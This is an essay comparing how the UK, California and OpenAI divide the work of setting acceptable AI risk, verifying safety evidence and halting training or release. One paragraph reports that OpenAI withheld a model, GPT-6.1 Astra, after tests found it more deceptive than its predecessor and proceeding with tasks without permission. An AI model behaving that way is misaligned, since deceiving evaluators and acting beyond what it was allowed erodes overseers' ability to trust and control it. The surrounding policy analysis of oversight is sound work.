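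The Commons committee wants Parliament to create a regulator separate from AISI. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* Bill summarises the plan:

- Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, with technical evidence from AISI.
- Developers of high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access.
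- The regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services.
- A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a reassessment.

The plan would add many of the missing powers and separate the main investigator from the decision-maker, much as the NRC does. The committee also says that firms, the public and Parliament are entitled to know what right of challenge exists. But the powers and duties in the Society's summary include no right for outsiders to bring a case before the regulator.

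The committee's hearing in October came closer to an adjudication dialogue. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before hearing from AISI and officials. However, the committee can only make recommendations. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reported that at the start of December the government was still offering companies AISI's help with independent evaluation and seeking an international agreement on outside checks.

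*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies can verify their claims. Companies do not need the state's approval to release a model. Verification can establish that a company ran the tests it described, but someone still has to decide whether the results justify the release.

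On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would go further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These are proposals, but Newsom had recently signed laws that set up a framework for independent verification organizations and a register of AI auditors.

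OpenAI's arrangements are internal. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". A report by the Chinese news site IT之家, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that several senior executives should review each case and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

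The veto puts a heavy burden on the team that wants to continue, since it has to satisfy every reviewer. If three reviewers each had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing a serious flaw, there would be an 87.5 percent chance that at least one noticed it. But if all three relied on the same misleading summary, the chance could be much lower. Their independence is also doubtful because they work for the same company. The suggested reviewers include the heads of research, whom the guidelines also make responsible for the safety case.

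OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, tests had shown that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is evidence that internal review can stop a release, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the models that passed deserved to. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, but both bodies belong to the organization whose claims are in question.

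| Function | UK at present | Commons committee's proposal | California | OpenAI's internal process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide how much risk is acceptable | Each developer | Ministers | Developers now; the state would set baseline standards under the proposals | OpenAI |
| Check the evidence | AISI, if the developer cooperates | Independent evaluators, whose work the regulator can require | Government bodies; independent testing would become compulsory under the proposals | OpenAI's own reviewers |
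| Stop training or release | The developer | The regulator | The developer; the state could also order an emergency shutdown under the proposals | Executives who can veto a training run; safety reviews before each later stage |

None of these arrangements clearly gives anyone the job of arguing against the developer. An independent evaluator reports its findings, whether they help or hurt the developer, and need not pursue an objection after that. The arrangements also don't clearly entitle an outside challenger to a reasoned answer. The former employees who spoke in Parliament got the companies to respond in public, but nobody had to rule on whether the responses were good enough.
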